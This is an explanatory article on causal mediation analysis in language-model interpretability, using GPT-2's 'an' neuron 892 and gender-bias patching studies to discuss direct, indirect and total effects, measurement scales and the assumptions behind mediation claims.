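# When a Single Neuron Counts as a Causal Mediator in a Neural Network

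## Neurons, causal graphs and what a mediation claim says

A causal mediator is a variable on the path between a cause and an effect. In research on neural networks, the cause is usually a change in the input, the effect is a change in the output, and the candidate mediator is an internal part of the network, which can be as small as one neuron. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations, and they often claim that a particular neuron mediates a particular behaviour.

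One such claim concerns how GPT-2 Large, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, chooses between "a" and "an" before it has produced the word that follows. A team at an Apart Research hackathon looked for where the model makes this choice and wrote up the result in 2023 as *We found an neuron in GPT-2*. When they gave the model a text ending "I climbed up the apple tree and picked", it assigned "an" a probability of 64%. Replacing "apple" with "lemon" made it favour "a". They then ran the lemon text again, but set a single neuron, number 892 in layer 31, to the value it had taken on the apple text. The switch to "lemon" had reduced the logit difference, which is the gap between the model's raw scores for "an" and "a". Restoring that one neuron recovered 50% of the reduction, and restoring the whole block of neurons it belongs to recovered 49%.

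The sentence "neuron 892 mediates the choice of 'an'" could describe only what happened on this one pair of texts. It could also mean that GPT-2 Large stores its rule about vowels in this neuron, in which case one could predict the article in any new sentence from the neuron's activation, or remove the rule by holding that activation at zero. This difference can matter for more than grammar. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that refuses a request. The refusal may be mediated by a representation of toxicity or of something that merely tends to accompany it, such as the mention of a demographic group. A refusal mediated by toxicity is much more likely to generalize safely to untested requests.

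### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 is a transformer, as are most current language models. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) at the position of each token. In GPT-2 Large, each vector has 1,280 numbers. It starts as a fixed embedding of the token, and each of 36 layers adds something to it. This running sum is the residual stream. At the end, the model takes the dot product of the vector at the last position with a vector for every token in its vocabulary. The results are the logits, from which it picks the next token.

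A layer has two parts, an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention block moves information between positions. In the apple text, for example, the hackathon team's tests suggested that information about "apple" reaches the position of "picked" in layer 26. The MLP, which contains neurons like 892, then works on each position separately.

An MLP neuron does three things. It takes the dot product of the incoming vector x with its own input weights w, which yields one number. It passes that number through a nonlinear function σ; a simple choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The result is the neuron's activation, a. Finally it multiplies a fixed output vector d by the activation and adds the product to the residual stream. Leaving out constant terms, the whole block amounts to a sum over its neurons, as *A Primer on the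 Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out:

MLP(x) = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ, where aₖ = σ(wₖ · x)

The vectors w and d are fixed after training. Only the activation varies with the text, so a neuron's contribution at a given position depends on a single number. For neuron 892, the vector d has an unusually high dot product with the embedding of "an". When the neuron is active, it adds something close to that embedding to the stream, which raises the final score of "an".

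Many newer models use a gated version. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, mention Llama 3, whose MLPs follow a design called SwiGLU. Here each neuron has two sets of input weights, g and u, and its activation is a product:

aₖ = SiLU(gₖ · x) × (uₖ · x)

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU, and the factor that uses it is the gate. When the gate is near zero, the neuron adds almost nothing, whatever the other factor is. The other factor can be positive or negative, so a neuron with an open gate can add a negative multiple of its output vector d. A gated neuron's activation is the product of the two factors, before it multiplies d.

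### Two things called "neuron"

The literature uses "neuron" both for hidden units of this kind and for single coordinates of the vector that a layer outputs, such as the 517th of the 1,280 numbers in the residual stream. Mueller and colleagues use it for any coordinate of the output of a layer, an MLP or an attention block. From here on, "neuron" alone means a hidden unit of the MLP, and "coordinate" means an entry in one of the other vectors.

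Nothing in the architecture gives a residual-stream coordinate a special role. Every part of the network reads from the stream through one matrix of weights and writes to it through another. If we multiply everything that goes into the stream by an invertible matrix M, and everything that comes out by the inverse of M, the two cancel. The new network gives the same output on every input, but its 517th coordinate can now be a mixture of all the old ones. Normalisation steps complicate this a little, but with the common RMSNorm the argument holds when M is a rotation. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves a formal version for an idealised class of networks. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call such a set of axes a non-privileged basis and reserve the word "neuron" for privileged axes.

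The same move fails inside the MLP, because the nonlinear function acts on each number separately. Suppose two neurons with ReLU have the values 1 and −1 before the nonlinearity. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we rotate the pair by 45 degrees first, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The rotation changes the result, so the axes matter to the computation, which makes them a privileged basis. This is some reason to expect a network's features, the properties it represents, to line up with single neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues stress that this isn't guaranteed, and a network may represent more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap (the superposition hypothesis).

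In practice, the axes of the residual stream are somewhat special, although the algebra suggests they should be arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, rotated the stream of a model with 200 million parameters and found, as expected, almost no change in its performance. But before rotation, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values, which one wouldn't expect if training had picked the axes at random. They ruled out layer normalisation and rounding errors as causes and suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales the update of each weight separately. The post *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* supports this suspicion with a small model in which the effect disappeared when plain gradient descent replaced Adam.

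de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, measured how much these axes mean across 12 models. They matched each coordinate of one model with the best-correlated coordinate of another and checked the match on sentences they had held back. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is small but it appeared in every pair of models, and the best rotation they could find did far better than the original axes. Training seems to give residual-stream coordinates a slight privilege that the architecture does not.

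The choice of unit can therefore change a result substantially. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that could account for how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. The sets of MLP neurons were about a hundred times smaller than the sets of MLP output coordinates, although the output is a weighted sum of the same neurons. A finding that "neurons" are poor mediators may depend on which of these units the researchers tested.

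### The network as a causal graph

A causal graph consists of variables, drawn as nodes, and arrows that run from causes to their direct effects without forming a loop. In medicine or economics, such a graph is a hypothesis about the world. Mueller and colleagues point out that a neural network's computation graph is by definition the full causal graph from input to output. Researchers can observe every node and set any of them at will, which epidemiologists can seldom do. Finding a much smaller graph that still explains a particular behaviour remains difficult.

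In the full graph, a neuron has one node per token position because it has a separate activation at each. Arrows run to neuron 892 from the residual stream below it, and from neuron 892 to later layers and the output. No arrows run from it to other neurons in the same MLP, so the hackathon team could change it without changing the rest of the block.

Vig and colleagues introduced this way of analyzing language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), using an analogy from medicine. A drug may affect a patient directly, and it may also lead the patient to take aspirin, which has its own effects, so the aspirin is a mediator. The neuron corresponds to the aspirin because the input influences it and it influences the output. They studied gender bias with prompts such as "The nurse said that", and their neurons were coordinates of layer representations.

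Intervening on a node, usually written do(a = v), means running the network on an input, replacing the node's value with v when the computation reaches it, and computing everything downstream from the new value. This is different from selecting texts on which the neuron already has the value v. Those texts will also differ from others in many other ways, any of which might cause a difference in the output. An intervention doesn't change the text or anything upstream of the neuron.

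Ablation replaces an activation with an uninformative value, such as zero or the neuron's average over a set of texts. An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, replaces it with the same neuron's value on another input, as in the experiment with the apple and the lemon. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that some location inside the network holds the sum of the first two. On the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the value at that location with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6), which should be 9, changes the output to 9 + 3 = 12. The hypothesis passes the test if such predictions are correct for all pairs of inputs.

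### Why reading a concept off a neuron is not enough

Probing is an older method that takes less computation. A researcher trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict some property of the text from a network's activations, for instance whether the subject of a sentence is plural. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, but the rest of the network may not use it. If a neuron's activation tracked plurality perfectly but its output vector d consisted of zeros, the probe would succeed, yet deleting the neuron would change nothing. Geiger and colleagues construct a small network in which a probe finds information that, by design, plays no causal role.

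The problem also arises in real models. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties such as part of speech from the representations of the language model BERT and measured the effect on its predictions. A probe's accuracy in detecting a property did not correlate with the property's importance to the task. Because a probe can draw on thousands of activations, it can also fit accidental correlations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions or other methods must then confirm.

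Correlations are still useful alongside interventions. The patching experiment shows that neuron 892 contributes to the "an" prediction, but only for one pair of texts. The hackathon team ran about 10 million tokens of varied text through GPT-2 Large and found that the share of "an" predictions rose with the neuron's activation. This correlation alone would not show that the neuron contributes to the prediction, but it is some reason to expect the patching result to hold for other texts.

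### Four grades of claim

"This neuron mediates this behaviour" can stand for at least four claims, each of which asks for more than the one before.

The weakest claim is *influence*, which is true if setting the neuron's activation to another value changes the model's output. The usual test is ablation. Influence explains little about why the model treats two inputs differently. A neuron might have the same activation on the apple text and the lemon text, and later layers might depend on that constant contribution. Ablating the neuron would then disturb the output on both texts, even though it plays no part in the difference between the two outputs.

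*Transmission* is the claim that part of the effect of a given input contrast passes through the neuron. This is mediation in the strict sense, and an interchange intervention can test it. The neuron has to respond to the contrast, and that response has to affect the output. Neuron 892 meets this standard for "apple" against "lemon" when the effect is measured by the logit difference. The result may not hold for another pair of words or another measure.

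A claim of *content* adds that the neuron carries a named concept. As Barez and colleagues describe it, a neuron for the concept of blue has high activation wherever the word "blue" occurs and near-zero activation elsewhere, and manipulating it pushes the model's output towards or away from things to do with blue. Neuron 892's concept is uncertain. It might be "the next word begins with a vowel sound" or just "the next token is 'an'", and swapping "apple" for "lemon" changes both. The neuron's output vector fits the narrower reading better, though it also matches "An" with a capital. Such labels are easily wrong. The same team labelled neuron 1921 in layer 28 as the one for "though", then found that it also predicted "however". Those two words have related meanings, but a neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is polysemantic, and any single label for it would mislead.

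The strongest claim is *exclusivity*, that this neuron alone carries the concept for the behaviour. The evidence counts against this for neuron 892, because patching it left half of the logit difference unexplained and the team found other neurons whose output vectors also favour "an". Patching the entire MLP of layer 31 did no better than patching neuron 892 alone, but this shows only that the other neurons in the block added nothing on balance. Some may have made "an" more likely while others made it less likely. Establishing exclusivity would also require testing the other routes through the network, including any that become active only when neuron 892 is disabled.

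## Total, direct and indirect effects of one neuron

The hackathon team recovered half of the change in GPT-2 Large's preference for "an" by patching neuron 892. This fraction is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. Both terms come from research on people. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, examined how epidemiologists might separate an exposure's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, then defined these effects for any causal model, including nonlinear ones such as neural networks.

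### Four runs of one network

Let x now stand for the choice of input, with x = 0 for the original text and x = 1 for the changed text. M(x) is the activation that the neuron takes on that input. Y(x, m) is the output measure when the network runs on input x with the neuron set to m. Pearl writes x and m as subscripts, but the quantities are the same. Two texts and two activations allow four runs:

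| | Neuron at M(0) | Neuron at M(1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Original text** | Y(0, M(0)), an ordinary run | Y(0, M(1)), a patched run |
| **Changed text** | Y(1, M(0)), a patched run | Y(1, M(1)), an ordinary run |

Setting a neuron to the value it would have taken anyway changes nothing, so two of the four are ordinary runs. Each effect is a difference from the ordinary run on the original text:

Total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

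Natural direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

Natural indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

The total effect is the change in output when the text changes and the whole network, including the neuron, responds. The direct effect is the change in output when the text changes but the neuron keeps its old activation, so only other routes through the network can carry the change. The indirect effect is the change in output when the text stays the same and only the neuron is set to its new activation. With "lemon" as the original word and "apple" as the changed one, the hackathon team's patched run was Y(0, M(1)), the output for the "lemon" text with the neuron's activation from the "apple" text. The team found a natural indirect effect half the size of the total effect.

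The natural direct effect differs from the controlled direct effect, for which a researcher fixes the mediator at the same chosen value in both runs, for example by holding a neuron at zero. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because the drug does nothing when aspirin stays at its untreated level, which is none. The controlled direct effect is not zero if we supply aspirin in both cases, because the drug then works. The indirect effect has no controlled version, because fixing a variable cannot block the direct route.

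Natural direct and indirect effects are hard to measure in people. To find the indirect effect for one patient, a doctor would have to know how much aspirin the patient would take under treatment, and give that amount without the treatment. Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which the same people go through both conditions in turn, cannot separate the two effects without special assumptions. Pearl (2014) writes in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* that researchers then neglected natural effects for nine years. The difficulty largely disappears in a neural network, because researchers can measure both effects with interchange interventions, even for a single sentence.

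### From "nurse" to "man"

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* applies these definitions to the prompt "The nurse said that". The output measure is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". The model gives "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1.

Pearl used plain differences but allowed for other measures, such as proportional differences. Vig and colleagues chose these because the ratio varies widely from one prompt to another. They divided every effect by the ratio on the original text:

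Total effect = (13.1 − 0.14) / 0.14 ≈ 92.6

In other words, the change of word makes the ratio about 93.6 times as large.

Calculating one neuron's indirect and direct effects requires the two patched runs. For the indirect effect, the input is "The nurse said that", but at the position of "nurse" the neuron takes the value it had for "man". Suppose, with invented numbers, that this raises the ratio from 0.14 to 0.175. The natural indirect effect is 0.175 / 0.14 − 1 = 0.25. For the direct effect, the input is "The man said that", but the neuron keeps its value for "nurse". Suppose the ratio is now 10.5 instead of 13.1. The natural direct effect is 10.5 / 0.14 − 1 = 74.

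The "neurons" in this study are coordinates of layer representations, with the word embeddings counted as layer 0, so we cannot infer from the results how well MLP neurons would have done.

The team combined 17 sentence templates, such as "The … said that" and "The … cried because", with 169 professions, giving 2,873 prompts. They replaced stereotypically female professions with "man" and stereotypically male ones with "woman". They tested five versions of GPT-2, from a distilled model with 82 million parameters to one with about 1.6 billion. As a control, they ran GPT-2 Small with random weights. The random model's average total effect was 0.12, compared with 112.3 for the trained model, so nearly all the effect comes from training.

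### How few neurons carry the effect

Vig and colleagues ranked the neurons by their individual indirect effects and patched larger and larger sets from the top of the ranking to find out how widely the effect is spread. In GPT-2 Small, patching the top 4% matched the effect of patching all neurons together. Most of the remaining neurons added little, and many reduced the effect. Layers 0 and 1 contained 57% of the neurons in the top 4%. The team concluded that gender bias is sparse, meaning that a small part of the network carries most of it.

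The set-up guarantees some of this sparsity. The two prompts differ in one word, and the network receives that word only through its embedding. If we replace all the embedding coordinates of "nurse" with those of "man", the network computes exactly what it would for "man", and we get the whole total effect. This would be true whatever the network had learned about gender. GPT-2 Small has 768 coordinates in each of 13 layers, counting the embeddings, so the embedding layer makes up 7.7% of the neurons. The finding is that about half as many neurons are enough. We can learn little from this about where the model links nurses with women, because the embedding has to carry everything that distinguishes the two words.

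The pattern across layers also varied between kinds of model. In the GPT-2 models, the neurons with the strongest effects were in the embeddings and the first layer, and effects rose slightly in the middle layers. The five other models the team tested, including BERT and XLNet, did not share this exact pattern, and the team had no compelling explanation for the difference.

### Do the neurons work in synergy?

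Vig and colleagues also added up the indirect effects of all the single neurons and compared the sum with the joint effect of patching every neuron at once, which equals the total effect by construction. In GPT-2 Small, the sum was 4.0 and the joint effect was 112.3. They took this gap as evidence of synergy, meaning that neurons compound one another's effects.

However, proportional changes in a ratio don't sum to the joint change, even when the neurons don't interact. Suppose each of 20 neurons multiplies the ratio of "he" to "she" by 1.25, regardless of what the others do. Each has an indirect effect of 0.25, and these sum to 5. Together, the neurons multiply the ratio by 1.25^20, or about 87, which is an effect of about 86. This is about 17 times the sum of the individual effects, which looks like synergy even though there is no interaction. On a logarithmic scale, the effects sum correctly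 because each neuron adds log 1.25, or about 0.22, and all 20 together add 20 times that.

We can bound how much of the reported gap this could explain. If each neuron multiplies the ratio independently and the neurons' separate effects sum to S, their joint effect is at most eˢ − 1, because log(1 + x) ≤ x for any effect x. The last column of the table gives this upper limit, assuming all prompts behave alike. The other figures come from Vig and colleagues.

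| Model | Sum of single-neuron effects | All neurons together | Ceiling without interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 distilled | 6.8 | 130.9 | 897 |
| GPT-2 Small | 4.0 | 112.3 | 54 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 3.5 | 116.0 | 32 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.1 | 96.9 | 7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.9 | 225.2 | 17 |

In the distilled model, the choice of measure could account for the entire gap. In the others, the joint effect is above the ceiling, which seems to point to real interaction. But the effects vary widely between prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the total effect averaged 129 for stereotypically female professions and 15 for stereotypically male ones. A few prompts with large effects raise the ceiling sharply. If the single-neuron effects summed to 3.7 on nine-tenths of the prompts and to 6.7 on the rest, their average would still be 4.0, but the ceiling would be about 117, which is above the reported 112.3.

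Double counting, by contrast, inflates the sums in the table, so the true ceilings may be lower. A coordinate of the residual stream in one layer passes much of its value to the same coordinate in the next layer, and the team's maps show coordinates with similar effects across several layers in a row. Patching such a coordinate in an early or late layer can then produce much the same effect, which the sum counts each time. In a simple chain, where an input affects one neuron, that neuron affects a second, and only the second directly affects the output, each neuron's indirect effect equals the total effect, so the sum is twice the total.

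Some interaction is likely, especially in GPT-2 Large, where the prompts would have to vary enormously to explain the gap without it. But comparing 4.0 with 112.3 greatly exaggerates the interaction. If the prompts in GPT-2 Small were all alike, the joint effect on a log scale would be 4.7 and the sum at most 4.0. Settling the question would require calculating the effects in logs for each prompt.

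The same reasoning applies to the team's results for attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention block. The team tested heads on a different set of sentences, in which changing "she" to "he" should change who the pronoun refers to. The sum of the heads' separate effects differed from their joint effect by at most 11.3%, and the team concluded that heads work mostly independently. But the total effects were only between 0.12 and 1.05, and small proportional changes nearly add up by arithmetic alone. For example, two heads that each multiply a ratio by 1.1 have separate effects summing to 0.2 and a joint effect of 0.21. Neurons may have looked more synergistic than heads largely because the neuron experiment involved far larger effects.

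The shorter NeurIPS version of the work, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, studied only sparsity and did not include the claim about synergy. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that testing how individual neurons interact would take a great deal of computation. GPT-2 Small has roughly 10,000 coordinates, which form about 50 million pairs.

### The logit difference as a measure

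The logarithm of the ratio is already a familiar quantity. A language model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. When we take the ratio of two probabilities, that sum cancels:

log [p(he) / p(she)] = logit(he) − logit(she)

The right-hand side is the logit difference. It is about −2.0 for "nurse" and about 2.6 for "man", so the total effect is about 4.5. The neuron in the invented example, which multiplies the ratio by 1.25, has an indirect effect of 0.22 on this scale, or about 5% of the total. On the proportional scale, its indirect effect of 0.25 was less than 0.3% of the total of 92.6. A percentage like the 50% for neuron 892 therefore depends on the measure, and we cannot compare it with one calculated from probabilities.

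The logit difference is also preferable because the neurons' direct contributions to it add up, apart from the normalisation before the last step. They do so because the residual stream is a sum and the logits are dot products with it. Contributions that pass through later layers may still interact, but that interaction comes from the network rather than from the scale used to measure the effect.

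Vig and colleagues repeated several of their analyses with three other measures, including one based on a log ratio. The results were broadly similar, although the effects looked less sparse in absolute terms.

### Why direct and indirect effects may not add up to the total

It would be convenient if the total effect of changing a text were the sum of what goes through a neuron and what goes around it. In a linear model it is. A small example shows how this can fail. Let the output be

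y = x + m + xm, with m = x

and change x from 0 to 1. The mediator m also goes from 0 to 1, and y goes from 0 to 3, so the total effect is 3. If x changes while m stays at 0, y is 1, which is the natural direct effect. If x stays at 0 while m changes to 1, y is again 1, which is the natural indirect effect. The two add up to 2. The missing 1 comes from the term xm, which contributes only when both have changed.

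*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* includes a general formula for the missing part, which statisticians call the mediated interaction:

Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) + Y(0, M(0))

This is the effect of changing the text when the neuron has its new value, minus the effect of changing the text when the neuron has its old value. In the example, it is 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1.

The missing part can even be the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells an example from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie about a drug that activates a protein and then attacks a disease together with it. The drug cures the disease, but its direct effect is zero because it does nothing without the activated protein, and its indirect effect is zero because the protein does nothing without the drug.

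Something similar could happen in a language model, particularly in one with gated MLPs. Suppose that a later neuron multiplies a gate value, which an early neuron raises, by a second factor, which arrives by some other route. If both are near zero on the original text, patching the early neuron alone raises the gate value, but the product stays near zero because the second factor does. The early neuron's natural indirect effect is therefore close to zero, and a search that ranks neurons by this number would discard it, although the model's response to the changed text depends on it.

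One remedy is to measure the neuron's contribution on the changed text, where everything else has already responded. This gives the total indirect effect:

Total indirect effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

In the example with y = x + m + xm, the total indirect effect is 3 − 1 = 2. Adding the natural direct effect of 1 gives the total effect, 3. These two effects always sum to the total effect, because Y(1, M(0)) is added in one and subtracted in the other. For the neuron that opens a gate, the total indirect effect is large, since restoring its old activation closes the gate.

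The names often cause confusion. Robins and Greenland used the terms "pure direct effect" and "total indirect effect", as *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) recounts, and Pearl introduced the word "natural". Pearl defines the natural indirect effect with the input held at its original value, but some later authors use the same name for the total indirect effect. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), for instance, defines the natural indirect effect on the changed input and mentions Pearl's version as an alternative. De Stavola, Daniel and colleagues (2014), in *Mediation Analysis With Intermediate Confounding*, avoid the ambiguity by calling their version the "total natural indirect effect".

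Pearl objects to defining the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect. The two effects then sum to the total by definition, but the new quantity adds no information to the other two. This difference, called the total indirect effect, also describes the change in the wrong direction, since its value for going from text 0 to text 1 is the natural indirect effect of going from 1 back to 0, with the sign reversed. Pearl prefers to keep both the natural and the total indirect effect, because the first measures how much the mediator can explain by itself and the second measures how much of the response depends on it.

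In the apple and lemon example, running the lemon text with the neuron's apple value gives the natural indirect effect of changing "lemon" to "apple". The same run also gives the total indirect effect of changing "apple" to "lemon", with the opposite sign. To know which effect someone has measured, we need to know which text they used in the patched run and which text they treat as the original.

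Whether there is an interaction can depend on the measure. In the invented nurse example, the neuron multiplied the ratio by 1.25 on both texts, yet its direct effect of 74 and natural indirect effect of 0.25 add up to far less than the total of 92.6. The total indirect effect is about 19, so the neuron seems to account for a fifth of the total by that measure but almost none of it by the natural indirect effect. With the logit difference, both versions of the indirect effect are 0.22, and the direct and indirect effects add up exactly to the total.

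For attention heads, Vig and colleagues found that the direct and natural indirect effects added up to nearly the total effect, which they thought surprising in such a nonlinear model. They showed that the two effects add up to the total if a head's indirect effect is the same on both texts, which was roughly true of their data. The effects in that experiment were small, which again makes the result less surprising. Comparing the sum with the total is not informative when the mediator is the full set of neurons, because the direct effect is then zero by definition.

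Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022) changed both the measure and the definition of the indirect effect in *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*. They studied whether models notice that "Mia and Lin laughed" implies "Mia laughed", while "Mia and Lin pushed a rock" may not imply that Mia pushed one alone. Their measure was the log of the odds that a model denies the implication, and they used the total indirect effect, so their direct and indirect effects always sum to the total. In one model, DeBERTa-v2-xlarge, the average total effect was 0.86, and a single coordinate in layer 0 had an indirect effect of 0.67. Most coordinates had effects near zero. Both figures are on a log scale, so they can be compared, and one coordinate out of many thousands seems to account for more than three-quarters of the effect. Other coordinates could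 still have large effects, because the total indirect effects of several neurons need not sum to the total effect.

### Subject-verb agreement and the later use of indirect effects

Finlayson, Mueller and colleagues (2021) applied the method to grammar in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*. They changed the subject of a sentence from singular to plural, or the reverse, and measured how the ratio between the probabilities of the two verb forms changed. For sentences like "The athlete confuses", where the verb directly follows the subject, they found total effects between 1,000 and 5,000 in GPT-2 models. These are far larger than the effects for gender bias, although the difference is less than twofold on a log scale.

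They then patched neurons one at a time and averaged the indirect effects of the top 5% in each layer. When the verb came right after the subject, the effects grew towards the last layers. When one or more words separated them, the effects peaked in the embeddings and the upper-middle layers and then fell to zero. The team concluded that GPT-2 has two distinct mechanisms for agreement. Sentence structures that linguists would consider similar tended to share more of their top neurons. In a model with random weights, the indirect effects were close to zero beyond the embeddings.

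The case for two mechanisms is weaker if the team patched neurons at the position of the changed word, as in the work on gender bias. When the verb directly follows the subject, the model predicts the verb from the subject's position, so a patch there in the last layer can affect the prediction. When a word separates them, the model predicts the verb from a later position, and no attention layer remains to carry a last-layer change there. The patch then has zero effect whatever the mechanism. Part of the difference between the two patterns would therefore reflect how information has to move through any transformer.

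In a survey published in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026, Mueller and colleagues present the whole field in terms of causal mediation. They credit Vig and colleagues with popularising the causal approach and encouraging others to trace behaviours to particular neurons and attention heads. In their view, single neurons have the advantage that researchers can test every one without a prior hypothesis about how the model works. Doing so takes at least one run per neuron, which comes to about 29 million patched runs for the gender prompts and GPT-2 Small. Faster methods use gradients to estimate all the effects at once, but their estimates are linear approximations and not always accurate.

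Testing every set of neurons is infeasible because the number of sets doubles with each additional neuron. Searches like the one for the top 4% instead add neurons in order of their individual effects. Mueller and colleagues do not think this fully solves the problem of assigning credit to groups. A neuron that matters only in combination with others, like the one that opens a gate, would rank low and be added late.

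The survey also uses "indirect effect" more broadly than Pearl does. Its formula compares an ordinary run with a run on the same text in which the mediator has a different value, from any source. An ablation therefore counts as measuring an indirect effect, although it tests only whether the mediator influences the output, not whether it transmits the effect of a change in the input.

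## The assumptions, and the value the neuron is set to

An ablation and an interchange intervention can lead to different conclusions about the same neuron because they set it to different values. In a neural network, the choice of value causes more problems than most of the assumptions that worry statisticians. Those assumptions are hard to satisfy in medicine, but almost none of them are a problem in a network.

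### What mediation analysis assumes in medicine

Suppose a study records who took a drug, how much aspirin each patient took and how well each recovered. Estimating the drug's natural direct and indirect effects from these data requires four kinds of assumption. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2026) states them formally.

*Consistency* means that a patient who happened to take the drug and two aspirins fared just as they would have if a doctor had given them the same treatment. It rules out vaguely defined causes. The post *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* borrows an example from the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán: whether obesity causes death has no definite answer until someone specifies how, and over what period, a person's weight would change.

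*Positivity* means that every kind of patient had some chance of getting the drug and some chance of not getting it, and in either case some chance of taking each amount of aspirin. If patients with stomach ulcers never take aspirin, positivity fails, and the records cannot show what aspirin would do to them.

*No unmeasured confounding* means that no two of the drug, aspirin use and recovery share a hidden cause. Assigning the drug at random removes hidden causes of who takes it, but not of how much aspirin people take. For example, patients in more pain may take more aspirin and may also recover more slowly.

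*Cross-world independence* is the strangest of the four assumptions. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the amount of aspirin someone would take without the drug must be unrelated to how they would fare with the drug and some fixed amount of aspirin. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) describes how this could fail, using an imagined study of whether knee surgery improves older people's quality of life by letting them walk faster. A gene slows walking in people who don't have the surgery. In people who do, the artificial joint removes this effect, but the gene worsens scarring, which lowers their quality of life. How fast someone would walk without surgery is therefore related to what their quality of life would be with it. No patient is ever in both situations, so nobody could find this connection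 in the study's data.

The assumption also generally fails when the treatment changes another variable that affects both the mediator and the outcome. If the drug causes nausea, and nausea affects both aspirin use and recovery, measuring everyone's nausea doesn't solve the problem. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025) write in *Challenges in Statistics* that randomisation cannot enforce cross-world independence and that no data could refute it. *A First Course in Causal Inference* calls it "fundamentally metaphysical".

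### Why a neural network escapes them

Researchers can read every variable in a network, set any of them, and rerun the same text as often as they like. Each ability removes part of the problem.

Reading every activation removes the worry about hidden variables, but recordings of ordinary runs, however many, would still not be enough in general to work out the natural effects. Changing the text changes all the activations below neuron 892, and these affect both the neuron and, by other routes, the output. Nausea has the same role in the drug example. Positivity would also fail, because a given text always produces the same activation in the neuron, so the recordings contain no case of that text with a different one.

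Setting the neuron's value deals with both difficulties. Activations in earlier layers no longer determine the value, so they cannot create a misleading correlation between the neuron and the output. The researcher also doesn't need the text to produce that value naturally. Consistency is easy to satisfy too, because later layers receive the activation only as a multiple of the neuron's output vector, however that activation was produced.

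Rerunning the same text removes the need to assume cross-world independence. Statisticians need this assumption to estimate the average of Y(0, M(1)), which they can never observe, but a patched run computes Y(0, M(1)) for a particular text. Andrews and Didelez explain that checking the assumption in people would require a crossover trial without carryover, in which everything about a patient returns to its earlier state before the second condition begins. This is rarely possible in medicine, but a network with fixed weights starts every run in the same state.

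Neuroscientists ask the same question about real neurons and mostly lack these abilities. Jones and Kording (2019), in *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question*, begin with a favourable case, in which a stimulus s affects a behaviour b only through a recorded neuron r. The neuron's effect on the behaviour is then

Cov(s, b) / Cov(s, r)

which compares how strongly the behaviour varies with the stimulus and how strongly the neuron does. But experimenters typically record only a tiny proportion of the neurons. Suppose a stimulus raises the activity of two neurons by 2 each, and only the unrecorded one affects the behaviour, by 3 for every unit of activity. The behaviour rises by 6, and the formula gives the recorded neuron an effect of 6 / 2 = 3, although its true effect is zero. In a network, a researcher could set the recorded neuron to another value and find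 that nothing changes.

Jones and Kording conclude that unrecorded neurons make mediation analysis impossible in such experiments. They list four kinds of evidence that would make a claim more believable: the neurons' activity correlates with the stimulus and the behaviour, silencing them abolishes the behaviour, activating them produces it, and parallel pathways do not show the same activity. They describe experiments of this kind as rare and generally impossible in mammals, but all of them are feasible in a language model.

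### What the researcher still has to choose

A patched run gives the correct value of Y(0, M(1)), but only for the chosen texts, positions and variables. Changing "nurse" to "man" replaces a stereotypically female word with a male one, but it also replaces an occupation with a word that isn't one. A neuron that responds to occupations regardless of gender, and also affects the choice between "he" and "she", would have a real indirect effect for this contrast, but it would be a mistake to call it a gender neuron. Comparing "nurse" with a stereotypically male occupation, and "woman" with "man", would help because a neuron that responds only to whether a word is an occupation should not respond to either change.

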